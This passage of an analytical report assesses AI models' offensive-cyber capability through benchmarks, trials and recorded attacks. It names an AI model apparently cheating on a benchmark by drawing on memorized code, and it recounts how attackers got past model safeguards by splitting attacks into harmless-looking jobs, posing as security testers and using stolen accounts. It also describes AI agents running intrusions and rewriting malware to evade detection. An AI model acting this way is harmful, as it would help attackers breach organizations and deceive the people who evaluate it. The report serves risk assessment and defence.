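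ARTEMIS's widely quoted price of $18 an hour is for its GPT-5 version, which came seventh, and nearly half of that version's reports were invalid. The mixed version came second and cost $59 an hour, about the same as the average American penetration tester at $60. Even so, at these rates, ten hours of work cost about $30 per valid report for the GPT-5 version, $66 for the mixed version and $87 for the average professional. These figures exclude the time people spent supervising the agents and checking their reports. The professionals needed much less checking, because 69 of their 71 reports were valid.

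### What the agents missed and what the people missed

Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a device that lets someone operate a computer from a web page. ARTEMIS, which works by typing commands, had trouble with the graphical page. It looked up known problems with TinyPilot, reported some minor configuration mistakes and moved on.

The same limitation caused false reports. When a login attempt failed, some websites sent ARTEMIS back to the login page with a code meaning "OK", and ARTEMIS reported that the password had worked. A person would have seen the login page and realized that the attempt had failed.

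But working without a browser also helped ARTEMIS. Six professionals broke into a server's management controller through its web page. An older controller had the same flaw, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers blocked the page. The professionals gave up on it, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in. ARTEMIS could also follow up several leads at once, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable directory server and never went back to it.

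Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed. They tried five levels of hint for each flaw, with up to two hours per attempt. It succeeded in 8 of the 20 attempts and found every flaw at least once. They concluded that it had more trouble recognizing what to look for than exploiting what it found. Benchmarks such as CyberGym do not test the first of these skills.

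Many of the flaws on this network were default passwords, outdated software and shared folders open to anyone. The study therefore provides little evidence about building exploits for a browser or a kernel. It supports the claim that, by 2025, a good scaffold could do a day of an OC2 professional's work on a large, poorly maintained network. The participants began with accounts on the network, which RAND's OC2 attacker doesn't have, though a stolen student password would have given the same access.

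### How a model with half marks came second

Lin and colleagues note that leading models scored around 50% or below on benchmarks such as Cybench and BountyBench's detection tasks. That figure was already out of date for the best models when the study came out in December 2025, since the top Cybench score had reached 82% in November, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. The figure was about right for the models in the study, though, and three of the agents have scores on both tests.

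| Agent and model | Cybench | Score on the network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

With GPT-5, the two scaffolds were about one puzzle apart on Cybench, but ARTEMIS scored 2.7 times as high on the network. Each Cybench puzzle involves a single target, so an agent gains little from the ability to track thousands of machines. An evaluator who used only Cybench would have concluded that the scaffold hardly mattered. GPT-5 also scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench, while Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher on the network, though with one run each this could be chance.

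Cybench underestimated agents on this network, at least for anyone who read 50% as "half as good as a professional". It includes puzzles that took the fastest human team many hours, while an attacker on a network of 8,000 machines can skip the hard targets and look for a machine with a default password. In the kernel audits, most of the remaining flaws were probably hard to find, but every professional found at least one critical flaw on this network, so it had plenty of easy ones. The study is now a low estimate of what agents can do on such a network, because newer models would presumably do better.

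### RAND's trial with 157 people

ARTEMIS worked without human help, so its result doesn't show how much AI adds to a person's ability. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial that the UK's AISI commissioned from RAND to measure this. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 novices and more technical people attempted three chains of hacking tasks, which covered moving through a network, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half of the participants could use AI models, including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The targets were practice systems rather than live ones.

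AI made little measurable difference to whether people finished. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

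AI may still have helped. If half of the participants were novices, there would have been about 39 in each group, and the 18-point gain would have a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. The result is compatible with no effect, but also with a substantial gain of more than 35 points.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and enough motivation to keep going. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study of 38 novices and 101 attempts at tasks chosen to suit beginners, participants with AI-written code also got further, by nearly one step on average. This kind of help might add new attackers more than it improves existing ones, because people who would have given up early may carry on.

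The models' safeguards also hindered some participants. Half of the RAND participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that half had to ask at least three more times.

RAND's own researchers soon surpassed this result. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no real hacking knowledge and did little more than deal with hung processes. On one target, a model used progress left by a different model, so not every solution was entirely independent.

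The Claude Code experiment used newer models than the earlier one. Claude Code could also run commands itself, whereas the participants in the earlier experiment had used their models as chatbots and had to carry out the advice. ARTEMIS did well with models from 2025, which suggests that the ability to run commands accounts for a good part of the improvement.

Benchmark scores therefore overstated what people could do with chatbots. A model that could solve nearly half of Cybench's puzzles did little for a novice who had to type in the commands and recognize when something had gone wrong. With an agent, the user's skill matters less and the model's own score predicts the outcome better. However, Sperisen and colleagues didn't recruit novices for the second experiment, so their claim that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do this is still partly an inference, and RAND's trial needs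 to be repeated with agents.

### FrontierCyber

A comparison on a live network is hard to repeat, because the owner fixes the flaws afterwards. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark meant to avoid this problem. It uses current phones, routers, databases and other real products, and keeps their normal defenses where the setup allows. The benchmark adds no flaws to these products and gives the model no hints about where to look. Each challenge specifies where the model starts and what it must achieve, such as reading a protected file on a phone. A model that succeeds finds a hidden value, which serves as proof.

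Irregular also plants markers that reveal partial progress. One example is an app with a made-up name, installed on a phone that the model attacks through the browser. The browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are installed, so if that name appears in the model's output, the model has probably found a real flaw, even if it never completes the task.

Testing models on unknown flaws makes memorization less of a problem. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that when Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on flaws planted in open-source code, remembered code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what the evaluator changed, but an attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no clean copy to compare with. Tests with planted flaws can therefore overstate skill at discovery.

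Irregular argues that scattered zero-day finds can't replace this sort of measurement. Such finds depend on which software people chose, when they looked, how good their tools were and how lucky they got. After a flaw is disclosed, nobody can use it to test whether another model would have discovered it. The vulnerable code may not run when people use the product normally, so a find doesn't necessarily amount to an attack.

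This objection is valid for comparisons between models, and it applies to most of the evidence from bug bounties and outside researchers. It is less convincing against OpenAI's kernel searches, because OpenAI used the same scaffold twice and reported how many candidates failed.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the results for two OpenAI models on the same 226 challenges, grouped by how difficult Irregular expected them to be.

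| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 15% (34) | 38% (86) |

Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was nearly flat until the top difficulty group. Irregular's usual method can't give a clear level unless success falls steadily as difficulty rises. The company says it corrects its difficulty estimates after seeing how models solve the challenges. Until it does, the total number solved is more informative than the difficulty labels.

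The zeros in the Elite row are also weaker evidence of inability than they seem. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports only seven Elite challenges, and a model with a true success rate of 35% would fail all seven about 5% of the time.

In an earlier round, Irregular recorded 19 successes in 197 challenges for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 10%. The same model scored 15% on the later set. Irregular warns against comparing results from different dates, because the challenges change, flaws become public and software makers fix them. Those changes alone could explain the rise from 10% to 15%.

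### What the models did to real products

GPT-6 Astra found a new memory flaw in a widely used database and wrote an exploit that ran commands on the server. It found a way for an app with read-only access to text messages to change or delete them on an up-to-date phone. It also exploited a new flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine, but only with the browser's sandbox switched off.

GPT-5.6 Sol's best case shows how little time defenders may have. While trying to break out of a sandbox, it found a fix that developers had merged into the public source code 55 minutes before the test began. It identified the flaw and had a working exploit five hours after the merge. The fixed version came out four days later, so an attacker could have used the exploit for most of that time.

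AISI has reported a similar result in a real cloud setup. For under £150, one model found a five-step attack chain that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. As with the OpenBSD search, the fairer figure is the cost of the whole project, which AISI puts at under £1,000. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the problem.

Simpler tests overstated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do against an unfamiliar system. In the earlier round, it solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard single-objective tasks at least once, but only a tenth of FrontierCyber's challenges on real products. The simpler tasks also understated the improvement that followed. GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate for finding and exploiting flaws in those tasks from 85% to 100%, the maximum, but it solved 2.5 times as many FrontierCyber challenges as its predecessor.

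Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which rates the model Critical because, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems". Socket adds that, in OpenAI's own tests, the model built a privilege escalation exploit for a hardened operating system kernel within 12 hours. Both accounts can be true if "hardened" and "fully hardened" mean different things. FrontierCyber gives some reason to doubt that the model could take over the best-defended systems from outside, but little reason to doubt OpenAI's narrower kernel result.

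### Precision and recall without an answer key

FrontierCyber asks for one outcome per challenge. A penetration tester normally has to find as many flaws as possible, and Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, propose a way to score that. Most of them work at the security company Ethiack. They use two standard measures:

precision = real flaws reported / (real flaws reported + false reports)

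recall = real flaws reported / all real flaws in the target

Precision is close to the valid-report rate, except that Conde and colleagues count duplicates separately. Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows how many flaws a real system has, so they start with a list of known flaws and keep adding to it. A language model matches each report to the list, and each flaw counts only once. Experts periodically review the unmatched reports, add any real flaws to the list, and rescore all the agents.

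The results from the university network show why both precision and recall matter. The ten professionals together found 49 different flaws. The winner had perfect precision but found only 13, for a recall of at most 27%. The mixed version of ARTEMIS, which ranked second, found nine, for a recall of at most 18%.

Conde and colleagues also recommend repeating each run and combining the results. Suppose a website has 100 flaws and one run reports 30 of them and 5 false ones. If three runs together report 50 real flaws and 15 false ones, recall rises from 30% to 50%, while precision falls from 86% to 77%. The combined figure is often the relevant one for judging an attacker.

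Nine combinations of agent and model searched three deliberately vulnerable web applications with 108 known flaws, and none found them all in one run. Claude Code did best overall, with a precision of 81%. The agent Strix, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, nearly doubled its recall over three runs and stayed fairly precise. With the same model, the agent PentAGI accumulated so many false reports that its score fell on a measure that favors precision. One application, from XBOW's set of puzzles, contains a single flag but 20 known flaws, so the usual scoring would have recorded one success and missed everything else an agent found.

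These were practice applications, and their flaws may have appeared in the models' training data. The method is still unproven on live systems, where experts will need much more time to review the unmatched reports.

### Permission to make noise

Nobody in these trials had to avoid being caught. On the university network, the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. ARTEMIS had up to eight sub-agents probing machines at once, which a security team would probably have noticed. The professionals also scanned the network heavily, so it isn't clear whether the permission helped them or ARTEMIS more. FrontierCyber keeps many technical defenses, but Irregular lists avoiding alarms only as a possible addition. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy had no security team watching either.

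This matters because the models have improved least at evasion. In Irregular's single-objective tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided detection 51% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52%. GPT-6 Astra never solved 2 of the 22 tasks, and both must have been evasion tasks because it averaged 100% in the other two categories. At a 52% success rate, an operation that had to evade detection five times in a row would have about a 4% chance of going unnoticed, assuming each attempt were independent.

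An OC2 attacker who can move on to an easier target loses little by setting off an alarm, but a spy at OC4 may need to stay undetected inside one network for months. The trials are therefore fairly good evidence about opportunistic attacks, but could greatly overstate how close an AI agent comes to matching a state intelligence operation.

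## What recorded attacks show

Real attackers have to break into actively defended systems, so their results are the most direct check on an estimate of attacker level. Attackers undoubtedly use AI now, but it is less clear how often they use it to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and least clear whether it has raised any attacker's level.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code to break into organizations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

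The operators built a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and handed them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defenses. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at times making several requests per second.

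People made the most important decisions. They chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen credentials and the choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on review. If the operator's shortest times correspond to Claude's shortest times, and the longest to the longest, the operator worked 3% to 6% as long as Claude. That is less than the 10% to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people, presumably because they also had to set up each attack.

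The group relied mostly on open-source penetration testing tools, and the code it wrote mainly connected them to Claude. The model also made many mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Thacker and JD had the same problem with their hackbot, whose raw findings were mostly false.

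A state-sponsored group could probably run OC4 operations before it had Claude. The campaign is therefore strong evidence that a 2025 model could do much of the labor in such an operation, but weak evidence that the model raised any attacker's level. We also don't know how many of the 30 targets the group would have breached without AI.

Even so, the campaign went further than tests at the time would have suggested. Seven months later, AISI would say only that the much stronger Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. Skilled supervisors who checked the model's work and chose its next target seem to have made up for much of the model's weakness.

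### What a count of techniques misses

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They used the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue to list the techniques each user had sought Claude's help with. This produced 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account.

| What the attackers used Claude for | Share of accounts |
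|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a machine | 56% |
| Disabling or evading defenses | 55% |
| Moving between machines in a network | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used the model to prepare for an attack, and few used it to move around inside a victim's network. Writing malware doesn't require a new vulnerability, since the attacker can get someone to open it as an attachment. The mapping is good evidence that attackers use AI widely, but it doesn't suggest that most of them use it to find vulnerabilities.

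Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent and skill, up to 35 for how much the model and the chosen interface could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm. GTG-1002 scored 100. It had used 30 techniques, nearly twice the median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many and several low-risk ones used more. Across all accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for about 7% of the variation in the scores.

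Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration set GTG-1002 apart. Its framework let the model choose a step, carry it out, check the result and move to the next stage without waiting for a person. ATT&CK has entries for exploiting a server and stealing passwords, but none for software that chooses and links these steps on its own. Two attackers can therefore have identical lists of techniques even if one asks for a script each week and the other runs the whole list overnight against ten targets.

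The argument about orchestration is plausible, and it fits the trial on the university network, where two scaffolds with nearly equal Cybench scores got very different results. But the risk scores are weaker support for it than they appear. They include points for harm and for interfaces that allow automation, so an automated campaign that broke into government agencies was bound to score highly. The argument also rests mainly on one group. The data do show that a checklist of techniques is a poor guide to how dangerous an attacker is, at least by Anthropic's measure. An evaluator who tests a model's skills one at a time could similarly misjudge how dangerous the model is.

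The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think less skilled attackers had started using models in live operations, but they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample is also selective, since it includes only accounts whose activity Anthropic could describe in enough detail.

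### Zero-days that attackers built with AI

An AI company can read its own users' requests to spot an attacker building a zero-day exploit with AI, and a threat intelligence team can spot one by studying the code that attackers leave behind.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a case of the second kind. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminal groups had planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers, but the attacker still needed a valid password. Google alerted the software's makers and may have stopped the attack before it began.

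Google has high confidence that AI helped both find the flaw and write the exploit. It bases this on the exploit script, which had long explanatory comments, a made-up severity score and the tidy layout of a textbook example, all typical of code from a language model. The script is much better evidence that AI helped write the exploit than that it helped find the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. Google also points out that the flaw was a mistaken assumption by the developers about whom to trust, a kind of error that ordinary bug-finding tools tend to miss and language models are good at noticing. This makes it plausible that AI helped find the flaw but doesn't establish it.

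Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds two cases based on the attackers' use of Claude. In one, a French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented WordPress flaw, and used the exploit to create administrator accounts on at least four websites. Anthropic doesn't say whether the activist or Claude found the flaw.

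The other case is a Chinese-speaking group that ran what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry. Its agents reverse-engineered the software of network appliances, such as those that protect a company's internet connection. They proposed flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on the group's own copies until one worked. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also found several unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab. It tried to exploit appliances belonging to several governments, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the new exploits worked there.

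The table grades the evidence in each case, and includes the flaw that GTG-1002 exploited in 2025.

| Case | AI found the flaw | AI helped build the exploit | The exploit worked on real victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor bypass | Plausible, from the type of flaw | Very likely, from the script | Unknown, perhaps prevented |
| WordPress flaw | Unknown | Yes, from the attacker's use of Claude | Yes, on at least four sites |
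| Exploit foundry | Yes, though many finds are only "possible" | Yes, from the attackers' use of Claude | Attempts only |
| GTG-1002's flaw | Yes, from the attackers' use of Claude | Yes, from the attackers' use of Claude | Yes, but the flaw may not have been a zero-day |

None of these four cases firmly shows an attacker using AI to find a zero-day, build the exploit and break into a victim with it. But this has probably happened, since each step appears in at least one of the cases.

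Attackers also use AI on vulnerabilities that are already public. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check exploits for them. Other attackers experimented with giving a model more than 85,000 past cases from a Chinese bug bounty platform to make it analyze code more like an expert. Known flaws attract less attention than zero-days, but attackers can still use them against anyone who is slow to install fixes.

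### Whether AI raised the attackers' level

Anthropic argues that AI has largely closed the gap between state hackers and lone operators, and its cases support part of that claim. The press stated the claim more strongly, as in CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

The best example is the activist, who targeted 42 organizations and gained internal access to at least 14. The activist stole roughly 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members, and built a search engine for people linked to a political movement. The campaign ran for a month on stolen access keys, so other people paid for the AI. The activist had the resources of an OC2 operation, but the amount of work looks more like a small team's, which puts the campaign closer to OC3.

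However, we don't know how skilled the activist was to begin with. Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, but doesn't estimate what the same person would have managed without AI. Political parties and think tanks may also be easier targets than the banks and large companies that OC3 gangs pursue.

The foundry is weaker evidence of uplift than it seems from CyberScoop's description of it as the work of two Chinese undergraduates. According to Anthropic, two of the group's operators were students. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. People with that background are already close to the OC2 professional. A dozen real zero-days a month would still be remarkable for them, but nobody outside the group has said how many of the possible finds were real.

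AI mainly made established criminals faster. Anthropic identified several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another attack, a single stolen token led to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. ShinyHunters had carried out large data thefts before, so these cases show attackers doing more at the level they had already reached.

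A Russian espionage group used AI to keep its malware hidden. Its agents checked whether security products detected the malware, and if so, rewrote it until the products no longer did. Evasion was the weakest skill in Irregular's tests, but an attacker who can test each version in private needs only one success. At GPT-6 Astra's 52% success rate, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts would be 97% (1 − 0.48^5). The attacker can't rehearse staying unnoticed inside a network for months in the same way.

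Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. It found that none of them depended on a technique defenders had never seen. RAND defines OC5 as requiring expertise years ahead of what is public, so "state-level" fairly describes the volume of some of these campaigns but not their methods.

### After the PHP disclosure

Expert teams had learned, with AI's help, to exploit two PHP flaws together called PHP2Shell. PHP's developers released the fixes on October 21, 2026, and anyone could then study them. If widely available models let ordinary attackers turn a published fix into a working exploit, a wave of break-ins should have followed within days.

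The developers had prepared by arranging for the biggest web hosts to get the fixes before the public did, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026). Whittaker thinks the details mostly stayed secret, but some got out. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to October 17. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) reports that the security firm's decoy servers received the first request resembling an exploit about 16 hours before the fix. Amazon also saw some exploitation before the release. Whittaker infers that a few highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

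The day after the release, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that banks in Japan had gone offline in response. By then, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attack attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded.

The attempts kept increasing. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by the morning of October 26, a research lab in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests to its decoys and sensors from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Of those addresses, 171 had moved from probing to sending code. Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, recorded 35 successful takeovers of decoy servers. Karimi had set up the servers to make the attack easier, so the takeovers prove that some attackers had a working exploit, but not that it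 would work on an ordinary website.

Counts of attempts are a poor measure of danger here. Fastly, which also protects websites, saw two unrelated campaigns sending similar-looking traffic at the same time. Many of the exploits people sent probably didn't work. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria wrote in late October that every public exploit appeared to be broken and that there was no sign of a breach caused by the flaws.

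Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, linked an attack on a European government agency to the PHP flaws, but withdrew the statement two days later because it couldn't confirm how the attackers got in. As of the afternoon of October 26, SC Media UK knew of no public report of a successful attack on a real organization.

Yet experts could exploit the flaws in practice. The chief executive of Trail of Bits said the firm's unreleased exploit worked reliably against standard server setups with normal defenses on. Hundreds of attackers were apparently still failing to do the same five days after the fix became public.

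The headline of Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, says the exploit "ravages servers", which conflicts with the reports from a week earlier. On November 23, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported another flaw that reopened the same line of attack. By December 3, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted, which suggests that attackers had not taken over large numbers of websites in the meantime.

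Many people are known to have tried to break in, and researchers were watching for successes, so the lack of break-ins is fairly strong evidence that the models most attackers could use in October did not let them build a difficult exploit within days. This evidence does not extend to easier flaws, and it does not rule out that a few attackers had a good exploit and used it quietly.

### Why finds outnumber attacks

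Defenders reported thousands of vulnerabilities found with AI in 2026, many of them with working exploits. There are only a few well-documented cases of attackers building zero-days with AI. This gap has several possible explanations, which have different implications for the future.

For criminals, the most convincing explanation is that older methods take less effort. Anthropic found that most intrusions by the ShinyHunters affiliates began with stolen login details. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. If one app in 10,000 contained a working key, a modest rate assumed here for illustration, that search would yield 180 ways into other people's systems without any exploits. An attacker with a kernel exploit would still need a way in first, however easy the exploit was to obtain. If this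 explanation is right, better models should increase ordinary attacks more than zero-day attacks, which is what Anthropic's cases suggest.

Recorded attacks also reflect attackers' limited access to the best models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, only with the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Opus 4.6 was far worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Some attackers clearly wanted stronger models. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

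Safeguards on the models that attackers could access were less effective. GTG-1002 got past them with a false story about security testing, and the activist used other people's accounts. Downloadable models such as GLM-5.2 remove the obstacle altogether for attacks within their abilities. Restricted access is therefore a good explanation for the shortage of advanced exploits up to the summer of 2026, but it may not remain one for long.

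Fast patching probably prevented some attacks, and the early fixes for large web hosts are the clearest example. When defenders find a flaw first and fix it everywhere, attackers can't use it, so some of the defensive finds help explain the lack of attacks. But fixes protect only the machines that receive them, and Whittaker warned that millions of websites and servers were still unpatched at the end of October. Each fix also reveals where the flaw was, and GPT-5.6 Sol turned one into an exploit within hours.

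Some attacks may not have happened yet, or may not be public. Anthropic's latest cases end in August 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber. By September 2026, every class of attacker Anthropic investigated had adopted the way of working that GTG-1002 used in September 2025, which suggests that other attackers lag the first sophisticated users by up to a year. If the same delay applies to exploit building, attacks corresponding to the autumn's kernel and browser results would appear mostly in 2027.

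The remaining possibility is that attacks happen but nobody detects them or recognizes AI's part in them. If there were 1,000 break-ins using AI-built zero-days, victims might notice 300. Investigators might work out how the attacker got in for 150 of those, and the code might reveal AI's role in 15. If a third of those 15 became public, we would know of five. These rates are invented, but Unit 42's retraction shows how uncertain the middle step can be. Google's evidence was also fragile, because the criminals could have hidden the model's role by deleting the comments from their script.

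This explanation is strongest for state operations. Many of the experts RAND interviewed warned that most highly resourced state attacks never become public. A shortage of recorded cases is therefore very weak evidence about OC4 and OC5, the levels where attackers have the best reasons and the best means to stay hidden. Anthropic, an American company, found the 2025 campaign because the group ran it through Anthropic's service. It could not have detected a state agency running a downloaded model on its own computers.
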